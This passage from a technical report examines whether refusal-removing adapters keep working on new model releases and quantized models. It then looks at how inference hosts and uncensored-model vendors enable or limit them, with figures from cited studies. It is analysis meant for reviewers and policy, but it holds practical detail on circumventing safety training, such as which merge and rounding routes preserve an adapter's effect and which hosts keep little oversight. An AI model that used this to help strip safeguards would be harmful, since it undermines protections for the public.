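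Transfer also depended on direction. The update from snapshot 3 helped snapshots 4 and 5, but the updates from those two slightly lowered snapshot 3's score. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models in the same linearly connected region and that stronger models make better use of a transferred update. This experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because the strongest snapshots were also the closest together.

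Further fine-tuning reversed the damage. Snapshot 5 then scored between 77.2 and 78.8 with each of the four borrowed updates, including the one that had cut its score to 17.3. Anyone able to train the new model can therefore fix a poorly matched adapter, but could also train a new one instead.

### What happens to ordinary adapters

The Llama and OLMo experiments transferred full weight differences. Most published adapters are LoRA files, and the evidence on moving those to another model unchanged is less encouraging.

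Chen and colleagues moved personalised film-tagging adapters from Qwen3-4B to its point release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has the same layers and vocabulary. The adapters loaded without trouble, but their output matched the user's own tag 51.6% of the time, down from 58.9% on the old model, and accuracy fell for 18 of the 19 users. An adapter trained for the new model on public data, with no information about the individual user, scored 44.5%. By that comparison, the copied adapters kept about half of the benefit of personalisation.

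The average also hid changes in individual answers. The copied adapters mistagged 23% of the films they had previously tagged correctly, partly offset by new correct answers on other films. A refusal-removing adapter might likewise have a similar overall compliance rate on two releases but unlock different requests on each. A reviewer would see this only by comparing the answers one by one.

In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem as it affects a company that runs many adapters on one base model. They trained an adapter for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, on Llama 3.1 8B. Then they trained the base model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news articles in turn, and attached the unchanged adapter after each stage.

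The old adapter always performed worse on the updated model than on the original, but better than no adapter. Among the updated versions, it did best on the one produced by the news stage, even though that was the last of four rounds of training. Xu and colleagues suggest that news resembles the text Llama originally learned from, so that stage may have moved the model back towards its starting point. If that is right, the number of updates since an adapter's release is a weak predictor of whether it still works.

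Doing better than no adapter was easy here. In another part of the same study, the base model scored 26.2% on MMLU without an adapter, which is close to guessing. Lin and colleagues measured 66.8% for the same pretrained model with a different test setup. The adapter may have helped largely by teaching the model how to answer this kind of question, which probably transfers more easily than detailed knowledge.

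Xu and colleagues' method combines the old adapter with information about how the base model has changed, then trains the result further. Across six tasks this took 5,437 minutes, compared with 12,628 for training new adapters from scratch, and average accuracy was about one point higher. Starting from the old adapter alone took about 6,670 minutes. An outdated adapter can therefore shorten training, even where copying it unchanged gives poor results.

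However, Xu and colleagues only simulated updates. In their main experiments, they updated the base model with LoRA because they lacked the hardware to retrain every weight. A developer's real update may change the model much more. The researchers also didn't test further instruction or safety training, which is the kind of update that matters most for a refusal-removing adapter, though they expect their method to work after it.

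### Converting an adapter for another model

Several groups have tried to convert adapters to work on a different model without further training. Some of their results on harmless tasks are promising, but none shows that people can reliably move an ordinary adapter to any model they choose.

Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) report in *LoRA-X* that adapters for an artistic style could move between related image generators in the Stable Diffusion family with almost no loss. In one comparison, a transferred adapter scored 0.332 for image quality, and one trained directly on the target model scored 0.331. But LoRA-X is a special type of adapter that its maker has to design for transfer from the start, so it doesn't help with the ordinary LoRA files that people have already published.

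A later method from the same group, ProLoRA, does accept ordinary adapter files. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) used it to move adapters from Stable Diffusion XL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. These adapters teach an image generator to draw a particular object, such as someone's dog. The scores below measure how closely the generated pictures match the real object and the written prompt, and higher is better.

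| Adapter on SSD-1B | Likeness to the object (DINOv2) | Likeness to the object (CLIP) | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | 0.521 | 0.251 |
| Copied from the larger model | 0.475 | 0.719 | 0.300 |
| Converted with ProLoRA | 0.501 | 0.737 | 0.287 |
| Trained on SSD-1B itself | 0.539 | 0.745 | 0.294 |

Copying the adapter already worked fairly well between these two closely related models, and converting it with ProLoRA brought the result closer to that of direct training. By the DINOv2 measure, copying achieved about 66% of the gain from direct training and ProLoRA about 80%. However, copying matched the prompt slightly better than ProLoRA or direct training did.

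*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to chat models because it tested its method on small language models from different families, namely Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The target models had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the adapters were for four sets of multiple-choice questions. The paper reports that converted adapters improved accuracy by 0.848% on average, close to the 0.976% for adapters trained directly on each model.

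Those averages don't match the paper's detailed results. The 16 comparisons it lists average to a gain of about 0.67% for converted adapters and 1.32% for trained ones, so conversion achieved roughly half the benefit of training. Most of the converted adapters' gain comes from two of the 16 comparisons. Both use a test with only about 1,000 questions, so a difference of two or three points could partly be luck.

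The results also look better than they should because training helped so little on most of these tests. If a trained adapter barely improves a model, a converted one that does nothing will appear to match it. Training helped most for Llama on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, where the trained adapter improved the score by 7.69% and the converted one by 0.18%. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that conversion loses some task-specific information and works less well between models with different attention mechanisms.

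### Refusals may not transfer like skills

All these experiments measured skills such as solving equations, tagging films and drawing dogs. None took a refusal-removing adapter built for one release and measured how many refusals it removes from the next. There are reasons to expect such an adapter to transfer either better or worse than one that teaches a skill.

The main argument for better transfer is that removing refusals seems to be a simple change. A film-tagging adapter has to make the model pick the right tag out of 15 for each film, while a refusal-removing adapter mostly has to make it answer instead of declining. Refusals depend largely on a single internal direction, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. Even a badly matched adapter might therefore reduce refusals by disturbing the model.

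That last outcome would be of little use. The distant OLMo updates show that a mismatched update can destroy much of a model's ability. A model that produces nonsense doesn't refuse requests either, so a reviewer who counts only refusals could mistake a broken model for an uncensored one.

An adapter that makes only a simple change can lose its effect when the model changes. Suppose it suppresses one direction, and later training has rotated the direction that the new model uses for refusal. In this simplified picture, the adapter removes a share of the new signal equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. That is three-quarters of the signal after a rotation of 30 degrees, a quarter after 60, and nothing at 90. In a model that represents each piece of text with 4,096 numbers, two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the adapter would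 do almost nothing to a model retrained from scratch, though it might still work very well on a close relative.

New safety training is the main reason to expect worse transfer. A new release may refuse different requests or learn to refuse in a different way, for instance by reasoning over written rules before it answers. An adapter made for the old release contains nothing to counter these changes. Models learn most of their refusals in instruction training, and Llama's scores in competition mathematics show that this training can account for much of the difference between two releases.

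Safety training can matter this much even among closely related models, since some of the SmolLM2 versions that Agnihotri and colleagues tested kept far more of their refusals than others. But the researchers worked out the change separately for each version, so their results don't show what happens when someone applies one model's adapter to another.

The chat vectors and safety adapters described earlier show that changes affecting refusals can carry over to derivatives of the same base model, but the size of the effect varied widely. Removing refusals also may not follow the same pattern as adding them.

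On this evidence, a refusal-removing adapter will probably have some effect on a light fine-tune of its own base, and probably very little on a model retrained from scratch. On a point release, its effect could range from nearly full strength to almost none, particularly if the developer has changed the safety training. A reviewer shouldn't assume that a new release has made an old adapter harmless, or accept an uploader's claim that one file works on a whole family of models.

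A direct test gives the same requests to the old and new models, each with and without the adapter. Suppose the adapter raises compliance from 20% to 80% on the old model and from 10% to 40% on the new one. It has added 60 points to the first and 30 to the second, so about half of its effect has carried over. If the new model already answers half of the requests without an adapter, no adapter can add more than 50 points, so a smaller gain than on the old model wouldn't necessarily mean that the transfer had failed.

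## Will an adapter work on a quantized model?

Many adapters are made for 16-bit weights, but many people at home run a 4-bit copy of the model. An adapter kept as a separate file should lose little of its effect on such a copy. Merging the adapter into the weights and then rounding them is riskier, because the rounding can remove nearly all of the adapter's effect.

### The quantized model already had the error

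Quantization replaces a weight matrix W with W + E, where E is a table of rounding errors. The adapter's maker intended the layer to turn an input x into (W + BA)x. On the quantized copy, the layer computes this instead:

(W + E + BA)x = (W + BA)x + Ex

The output is off by Ex, the same error the quantized layer has without the adapter, when it outputs Wx + Ex. Quantization doesn't change the adapter's own term, BAx, as long as the software keeps B and A in higher precision, usually 16 bits.

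This holds for one layer and one input. In a whole model, errors in the early layers change the inputs to later ones. If an input is off by d, the adapter's output is off by BAd, and such errors can compound, though they seem to do so slowly. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compared pretrained models with randomly initialized ones that had closely matched rounding errors. It found that the errors grew more slowly in the pretrained models and changed their final output only a little. That is reassuring for moderate rounding, though the comparison was not about adapters.

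### Merging first and rounding afterwards

If someone merges the adapter first, quantization rounds W + BA, which can erase the adapter's change to a weight. Suppose a 4-bit format has 16 evenly spaced levels from −0.08 to 0.08, so the 15 gaps between them are each 0.0107 wide. An adapter that adds 0.002 to a weight changes its rounded value only if the weight was less than 0.002 below the point where rounding switches to the next level. That is true of about one weight in five (0.002 / 0.0107 = 0.19).

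| Original weight | Rounded, no adapter | Rounded, with separate adapter | Merged, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.0587 |

In the first row, merging and rounding erased the adapter's change. In the second, they made it more than five times too large. These errors cancel on average, because about a fifth of the weights move about five times too far and the rest don't move. A layer's output adds up thousands of weights, so the total can come out nearly right. If an adapter raises 4,096 weights by 0.002 each, and every input is 1, the output should rise by 8.19. After rounding, about 768 weights move up one level, and the output still rises by about 8.19, typically give or take 0.3.

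This averaging works only if the original weights lie scattered between the levels. In a model that is already quantized, every weight sits exactly on a level, half a gap (0.0053) from the nearest switching point. An increase of 0.002 is too small to move any weight to another level, so rounding the merged model gives back the old one. In a simple example from *DAQ* (2026), a weight of 5.0 plus an update of 0.3 makes 5.3, which rounds back to 5.

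Very small updates can also get lost when the weights are scattered, because so few weights move that their combined effect becomes unreliable. This has happened with unlearning, which changes a model's weights to make it forget something. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantizing such a model can bring the forgotten knowledge back, and that larger weight changes resist this better. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the gaps between levels are about 16 times wider at 4 bits than at 8, so an 8-bit copy often keeps a change that a 4-bit copy loses. But the unlearning in *KUDA* (2026) largely survived at both 8 and 4 bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine whether a change survives.

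### Training adapters on quantized models

Research on combining adapters with quantization began as a way to reduce the memory needed for training. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) kept the base model in 4 bits and trained a 16-bit adapter beside it. This cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters from over 780 GB to under 48 GB. They trained adapters for LLaMA models of four sizes on two sets of instructions, then tested general knowledge with MMLU. The average score was 53.1% with 4-bit bases, 53.0% with 16-bit bases, and 52.2% with bases in a cruder 4-bit format.

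So an adapter can work very well with 4-bit weights. But these adapters were trained with the rounded weights, so training could offset some of the rounding errors. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) counts this among the method's benefits. An adapter trained on 16-bit weights doesn't include this correction.

In *LoftQ*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a QLoRA adapter starts training at a disadvantage because the rounded base differs from the original model. They chose the rounded weights and the adapter's starting values together, so that the adapter corrected part of the rounding error from the start. The table shows scores for two Llama 2 models on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Ordinary LoRA on 16-bit weights scored 36.9 on the smaller model and 43.1 on the larger.

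| Average bits per weight | QLoRA, 7B | LoftQ, 7B | QLoRA, 13B | LoftQ, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 39.9 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| 2.5 | Training failed | 31.1 | Training failed | 41.1 |
| 2 | Training failed | 20.9 | Training failed | 25.4 |

Going from 4 bits to 3 did fairly little harm. Below 3 bits, the rounding errors were too large for a plain adapter to learn anything useful, even though it trained on the rounded weights. An adapter made for 16-bit weights is unlikely to do better there.

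An adapter trained on a quantized model can also be mismatched with the 16-bit original. A LoftQ adapter, for example, contains a correction for one set of rounding errors, so on the 16-bit model it would correct errors that aren't there. A reviewer who tests only at 16 bits could therefore underrate an adapter trained on a 4-bit base.

Another early method, *QA-LoRA* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023), restricts the form of the adapter so that it merges into a quantized model without loss. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as the exception. In general, fine-tuning and then quantizing gives a different model from quantizing and then fine-tuning. Adding an ordinary adapter to quantized weights produces values that the low-bit format can't store, so anyone who merges the two has to keep the result in higher precision or round it again.

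### What later measurements found

Few studies have taken an adapter trained at one precision and used it at another. *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025) ran a similar test on a small text classifier quantized to between 2.5 and 4 bits. A single adapter shared across these settings was much less accurate than adapters trained separately for each one. Most of that range is below the 4 bits people usually run, and the model was far smaller than a modern chat model, so the result is mainly evidence that adapters may transfer poorly under heavy compression.

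*EpiLoRA* (2026) tested 8-bit weights and measured how much next-token probabilities differed between the program training an adapter and the program generating text with it. The largest source of the difference was that the two programs held different versions of the base weights. Most of the rest came from rounding the activations, the numbers passed between layers. With matching weights and unrounded activations, the difference fell to the level seen when both programs run in ordinary 16-bit precision. Mismatched base weights therefore have a measurable effect even at 8 bits, although a small shift in probabilities may change few answers.

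The clearest figures concern merging. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary adapters on four models already stored in 4-bit formats. They tested each adapter separately from the model's weights, then merged it into them and rounded the weights again. One task was to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The table gives the percentage correct, with the middle column calculated from the merged score and the reported loss in accuracy.

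| Model | 4-bit base alone | Adapter kept separate | Merged and rounded again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 69.6 | 92.8 | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss, 120B | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 |

Merging removed most of the Llama adapter's gain and all of the Qwen adapter's. This is the case in the arithmetic above where every weight already sits on a quantization level. A more thorough search for the rounded weights closest to the merged ones doesn't help, because the closest are usually the old model's weights. GPTQ, a quantization method that uses sample text to offset rounding errors as it proceeds, kept 94% of the Llama adapter's gain.

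The other two models use a format in which each block of weights shares a scale that must be a power of two. In gpt-oss, the adapter's small changes altered the scale of 30% of the blocks. When Li and colleagues merged the adapter into those blocks alone, accuracy in one test was 89.6%, about the same as for the full merge. Merging it into only the other 70% gave 74.7%, compared with 74.6% for the base model. A different rounding rule, which searched for the closest match, cut gpt-oss's score in the table to 74.4%. The same adapter can therefore work or fail on the same model depending on how the software rounds.

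An adapter can also lose accuracy when it is moved between formats with the same bit width. The paper proposes an adapter that changes only the scales. When the researchers trained one for the first 4-bit format and merged it using the second format's scales, accuracy fell by 13.0 points on the banking task and 8.2 points on sorting news articles.

Li and colleagues work for Crusoe, a cloud company, and were promoting their own method, though they don't claim it is more accurate than the best existing way of merging. Most of their results come from single training runs, but chance can't explain drops of 23 and 37 points. They also say that the usual route, merging at 16 bits and then quantizing, causes the same loss, but they did not measure this. Their claim seems doubtful because their explanation depends on weights that are already at quantization levels, and 16-bit weights mostly aren't.

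Sokhansanj's results suggest that removed refusals usually stay removed on this route. His altered models complied with 80% of requests on average, so the twelve GGUF files among them must have averaged at least 67%, even if the other eight models answered every request. However, none of the twelve is known to be a merged adapter, and he had no 16-bit versions of the same files for comparison.

### Rounding alone can change refusals

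Quantization can change how often a model refuses, even without an adapter. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of six small models and various formats. In 7 of the 11 copies made with GPTQ or AWQ, which also relies on sample text, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of the models' writing held steady or improved. Llama 3.2 1B had the largest drops. An AI judge's labels showed a smaller maximum change for these copies, 57 points. The same labels showed a change of at most 2.7 points for Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format.

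*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. Of 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Two Qwen models showed no significant change on the same prompts. The table shows how other ways of rounding affected the Llama model.

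| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Change in compliance from 16 bits (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, default method | −10.3 |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 | −16.0 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | −5.2 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | +2.5 |
| Random errors as large as the default 4-bit ones (average of six) | −1.1 |

The 8-bit, AWQ and Q4_K_M changes are small enough to be due to chance. Since random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, Kaya concludes that the shift depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors. Adding half of the default error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text, so a general quality check would probably have missed the drop.

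The two studies disagree even about the same model and method. Kadadekar found GPTQ made Llama 3.2 3B refuse about 21 points less often, whereas Kaya found it made the model comply 5 points less often. They used different prompts, software and AI judges, and most of Kadadekar's harmful requests were direct. Either result could be right for the copy and prompts used, so a reviewer could not apply either as a correction to another model.

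Some programs also quantize the model's working memory of the conversation, called the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 320 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of them with an ordinary cache, 65.0% at 4 bits, 76.6% at 3 bits and 34.7% at 2 bits. So a model can refuse fewer harmful requests at runtime even though its weight files haven't changed.

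This makes it easy to mistake an effect of rounding for an effect of the adapter. Suppose a 16-bit model refuses 80% of unsafe requests, its 4-bit copy refuses 65%, and the 4-bit copy with an adapter refuses 20%. Comparing the first figure with the last gives a 60-point drop, but the adapter caused only 45 points of it. If rounding had made the model refuse more, the same comparison would have understated the adapter's effect.

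### Refusal-removing adapters remain untested

None of these studies tested a refusal-removing adapter at a different precision from the one it was made at. Such an adapter may still work, because the internal direction linked to refusal had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the original in every quantized copy where Kadadekar measured it. By the simplified calculation used earlier for new releases, an adapter that suppresses the original direction would still remove about 94% of the signal (0.97 squared). But some of those copies had lost most of their refusals even though the direction had barely changed, so this similarity doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave.

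A separate refusal-removing adapter will probably keep most of its effect on an 8-bit copy and on a typical 4-bit one. There is little evidence at 3 bits, and at 2 bits the base model may be too damaged for the question to matter much. It is also unknown whether rounding and an adapter together make answers less accurate than either does alone. Running the same requests with and without the adapter, at both 16 and 4 bits, would answer much of this for a given file.

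Testing a merged copy can mislead a reviewer about whether an adapter works. If someone merges a refusal-removing adapter into an already quantized model and the result still refuses, rounding may have erased the adapter's changes. The adapter could still work if loaded separately.

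## Inference services that run users' own adapters

Someone who has a refusal-removing adapter but no computer able to run its base model could try an inference service, which runs models on its own hardware and sends the answers over the internet. Several of these services let customers upload adapters. They can do this cheaply because many adapters can share one copy of a base model, as long as the adapters aren't merged into it.

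### How one base model serves many adapters

A graphics card can generate text for several users' requests at once, which engineers call batching, in little more time than it needs for one. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) measured how long a card took to add one token, about three-quarters of an English word, to each answer. With short texts, it took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 for 32 requests. With longer texts, it took 17 milliseconds for one request and 34 for 32, so batching still produced 16 times as much text per second.

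Services could normally batch only requests that used the same model. According to *CaraServe* (2024), a base model can be merged with only one adapter at a time, so a service that merges adapters needs a full copy of the model for each one. These copies take up memory, and the GPU can't batch requests across them.

Punica keeps the adapters separate. A layer with an adapter outputs Wx + BAx, where W is the same for every customer. If one customer has an adapter for legal writing and another has one for medical notes, the GPU computes Wx for both requests together. It then computes BAx for each customer with that customer's own B and A, and adds the result to that customer's output. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the second step adds less than 1% to the number of multiplications.

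Copying an adapter from the server's main memory to the GPU takes about 2 milliseconds, while generating a token takes around 30. On the same hardware, Punica produced up to 12 times as much text as existing systems and added 2 milliseconds to the time needed to generate each token.

In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) applied the same principle to far more adapters. Their system stores all the adapters in main memory and copies one to the GPU only when a current request needs it. They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and rank-8 adapters on a single 80 GB GPU. The table compares the number of requests it handled per second with the number handled by running a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter.

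| Adapters available | Shared base model | Separate merged copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Ran out of memory |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Ran out of memory |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Ran out of memory |

Increasing the number of adapters from 5 to 2,000 reduced speed by about 5%, or 10% in a test that included larger adapters. The slowdown was small because most of the 2,000 adapters are idle at any moment and take up only main memory. These tests used artificial requests, and a test based on real chatbot traffic involved only about 26 adapters. With just one adapter, merging it into the model was faster.

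Companies soon used this approach publicly. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B to thousands of users from one GPU. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, businesses now run thousands of specialised adapters on shared base models.

### What sharing saves, and for whom

A service that kept 100 full variants of an 8-billion-parameter model loaded, at 16 GB each, would need 1.6 TB for the weights. That would fill twenty 80 GB GPUs and leave no memory for processing customers' requests. If the variants were instead 100 MB adapters sharing one base model, the weights would take 26 GB (16 GB for the base model and 10 GB for the adapters) and fit on one GPU.

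Quantizing the models to 4 bits narrows the gap, but full checkpoints still take about 400 GB, compared with about 14 GB for one shared base model and its adapters. A service could also keep full checkpoints on disk until a customer asks for one, but it would then have to load 16 GB before answering, rather than a 100 MB adapter.

This saving depends entirely on somebody already running the base model. A person who rents a machine for one uncensored model needs 16 GB for a full checkpoint, or 16.1 GB for the base model and an adapter, so the adapter saves nothing. On a service that already runs the base model for other customers, that person needs only an extra 0.1 GB and a share of the computing time.

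Services that run users' own adapters hardly matter for an 8-billion-parameter model, since a quantized uncensored copy runs on a good laptop. They matter more for models that people can't run at home. Llama 3.3, at 140 GB, needs at least two 80 GB cards. The Punica paper estimates that an adapter adds 0.1% to 1% to a model's size, which would be 0.14 to 1.4 GB for Llama 3.3.

The difference is even clearer for the largest open models. At 16 bits, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 70 such cards. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it disappears once anyone with enough hardware decides to serve an altered version. A host that already runs the ordinary model and accepts adapters for it could remove the barrier unintentionally, whereas someone would have to devote a whole cluster to serving a full uncensored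 checkpoint of that size.

### Practical limits at current hosts

Current services don't make this as easy as the arithmetic suggests. Fireworks AI, an inference company, accepts adapters trained elsewhere and offers two main ways to run them. It can merge one adapter into the base model at deployment, or load several onto a shared base model. In both cases, the customer first deploys the base model, so running even one adapter requires a whole copy of it. Sharing therefore helps only customers with more than one adapter.

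Inference services would matter most here if they let customers load an adapter onto a model the company already runs and pay only for the text they process. Fireworks AI offers this arrangement only as a preview, on request and for some base models. The company can ask what the adapter is for when a customer requests access, though it may require requests more because of limited capacity than for safety.

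Another obstacle is that Fireworks AI can't attach separate adapters to models running at 8 or 4 bits, which is the default for many of its base models. The customer has to find a 16-bit version or merge the adapter into the model, which then needs its own deployment. Hosts gain the most from quantizing very large models, so the models that people can't run at home may also be the hardest to use with a hosted adapter. This limit may not last, since *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* describes a research system, LoRA-Inlaid, that serves multiple adapters on quantized models.

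Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters*, updated in August 2026, explains how customers can upload their own adapters to Workers AI, its model-hosting service. Anyscale, which sells software for running AI systems in the cloud, shows customers how to download public adapters from Hugging Face and serve them from their own cloud storage. According to an earlier version of Anyscale's guide, a new adapter is available immediately, without another deployment. A company that reviews models only when customers deploy them could therefore miss adapters added later.

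Nobody appears to have published evidence of how often people run refusal-removing adapters on such services. Outsiders would find it hard to collect because private uploads aren't listed publicly. According to Fireworks AI's *Custom Models*, uploads are encrypted and stay private to the customer's account by default. That is a sensible protection for a hospital or law firm, but it means only the host can look for these adapters.

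### Written rules and evidence of enforcement

Companies usually set out what customers may run on their services in contracts and acceptable use policies. Technical guides cover how to upload and run an adapter but include little about what is allowed. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that model developers use such policies to list prohibited content and uses, and make the policies binding through terms of service or a licence. A customer who uploads an adapter may therefore have to follow both the host's rules and the licence of the base model.

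Some rules seem to cover refusal-removing adapters directly. CloudSigma's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which governs a hosted AI service, forbids customers to circumvent safety measures built into models or its platform. It also bans phishing and unauthorised malware, and lets the company suspend or close an account immediately. Read literally, the first rule would prohibit loading a refusal-removing adapter even if the customer never asked a harmful question. A security team testing its own network might break that rule while following the others. The policy doesn't establish that CloudSigma accepts adapters at all, so it is mainly useful as an example of wording other hosts could adopt.

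The companies' documents differ too much in purpose for a fair ranking of their safety policies. What they do state covers different parts of the problem:

| Company | Relevant statement | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Uploaded models are private by default | Whether staff or software check what an adapter does |
| Anyscale | A new adapter can be used immediately | Whether the customer running the service checks it first |
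| CloudSigma | Customers may not circumvent a model's safety measures | How the company detects violations |
| Abliteration.ai | It does not store prompts or answers by default | How it would investigate misuse afterwards |

A strict written policy does not prove that a host enforces it, and Stanford CRFM describes enforcement of acceptable use policies as uneven. A reviewer assessing a host should therefore ask for evidence of enforcement, such as the number of adapters it has rejected, the number of accounts it has suspended, or the results of an independent test in which someone uploaded a prohibited adapter.

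Checking uploads can also miss refusal-removing adapters if the host lets customers train their own on its platform, because the host's training service can produce them without the customer uploading a suspicious file. *Guardrails Under Test* cites research in which a few dollars of fine-tuning removed the safety behaviour of a commercial model hosted by its developer.

### Services that sell uncensored models

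A customer who wants an uncensored model may not need an adapter, since some companies already run altered full models. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many hosts, offered only one uncensored model among 529 on 3 October 2025, according to Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, so we can infer little from this count about smaller companies that sell directly to customers.

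Venice.ai is one of those companies. When 10a Labs examined it, Venice offered 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including both mainstream models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and openly uncensored ones. The Dolphin edition that Venice commissioned is based on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and, according to Venice, refused only 2.2% of requests. One of Venice's uncensored text models cost $0.20 per million tokens of input (roughly 750,000 words), so an ordinary customer could afford to use it without needing the hardware to run it.

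The firm found 77 GitHub projects that used Venice's service or its Dolphin model. They included general chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot associated with cybercrime. The count combines projects that pay for Venice's service with projects that run the model themselves, so it doesn't show how much misuse happened on Venice's machines.

Abliteration.ai's service, launched in September 2026, works with a much more capable model. The company's page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* advertises models "without content restrictions", but a spokesperson said the models would not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. This statement doesn't show that the limits work. Abliteration suppresses refusals in general, so the company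 probably needs a filter or additional training to enforce them.

Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, told his followers that the service was a "nightmare scenario" and would encourage a grey market in altered versions of mainstream models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Gizmodo reported that no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models and that the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempted open models.

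SC Media reported that some security companies find uncensored models valuable for simulating attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models for this work. Fine-tuning could produce an adapter that helps with authorised security work and still refuses other harmful requests, though it takes more effort than buying access to a model that refuses very little.

By October 2026, the market had grown enough for a company to sell access to several of these hosts at once. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertises a single connection to altered models from multiple providers that switches automatically to another provider if one fails. This vendor's advertisement doesn't show how many people use the service, but Sokhansanj's figure of one model in 529 clearly no longer describes what is available.

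### What a host can control

A person who runs an altered model privately needs no account and leaves no record with a provider. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that there are also no outside filters, no terms of service to break and nobody who can withdraw access. A hosting service can restore all of these controls, but it has to choose to use them.

An account can link an adapter to a customer, but this helps only if the host knows who the customer is. Abliteration.ai launched its new service without robust identity checks. According to its data policy, *Zero Retention*, last updated in January 2026, it keeps token counts, request times, error codes and billing information but does not store prompts or answers by default. Police investigating a crime might therefore learn when an account used the service and how the customer paid, but not what the customer asked.

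Hosts have good reasons to limit logs. Prompts can contain medical records, legal advice or details of an unfixed security flaw, and storing them gives thieves another target. A host that keeps less text can still inspect requests while it processes them, but it then has little evidence for investigating a complaint later.

Output filters are probably the most useful control for hosted adapters, because they work whichever adapter the customer loads. They constrain the customer only if the host runs them. Abliteration.ai's optional moderation layer lets a business protect the users of its own product, but a customer who wants harmful answers can leave it off.

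A host can also remove an adapter or close an account. These steps work best when the customer has no copy of the model and can't easily run one. Abliteration.ai sells access to its altered GLM-5.3 but doesn't offer the weights for download, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). If it shut down the service, customers would lose that version, though they could look for another. Venice gave up this control over its Dolphin edition when the weights became public, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face.

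An uploaded adapter falls somewhere between these cases. Its owner presumably keeps the file, so closing the account doesn't destroy it, but the owner needs a machine that can run the base model. A laptop may be enough for a small model, but for a very large one the owner has to rent a cluster or find another host that accepts the adapter, so a few large hosts could make a real difference by refusing it. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends that inference providers check customers who run altered models "at scale", but a customer with one small adapter on a shared machine might use too little computing power to attract attention.

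## What adapter sharing for image models has shown

Nobody has counted refusal-removing adapters, so the nearest evidence on large-scale adapter sharing comes from image generators. The main site for sharing image-model adapters is Civitai, which started in 2022. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024. Many of its adapters are harmless, but tens of thousands have depicted real people, mostly women and apparently without their consent.

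### How Civitai works

Civitai's users build on a small number of shared base models, such as Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. They add adapters to make the base model generate a particular character, art style, object or person. Each adapter has a page that shows preview images, tags, a description and how popular it is. Other users can download the adapter, comment on it, rate it or tip its maker. Many adapters also have a trigger word or phrase that users put in the prompt to bring out what the adapter has learned.

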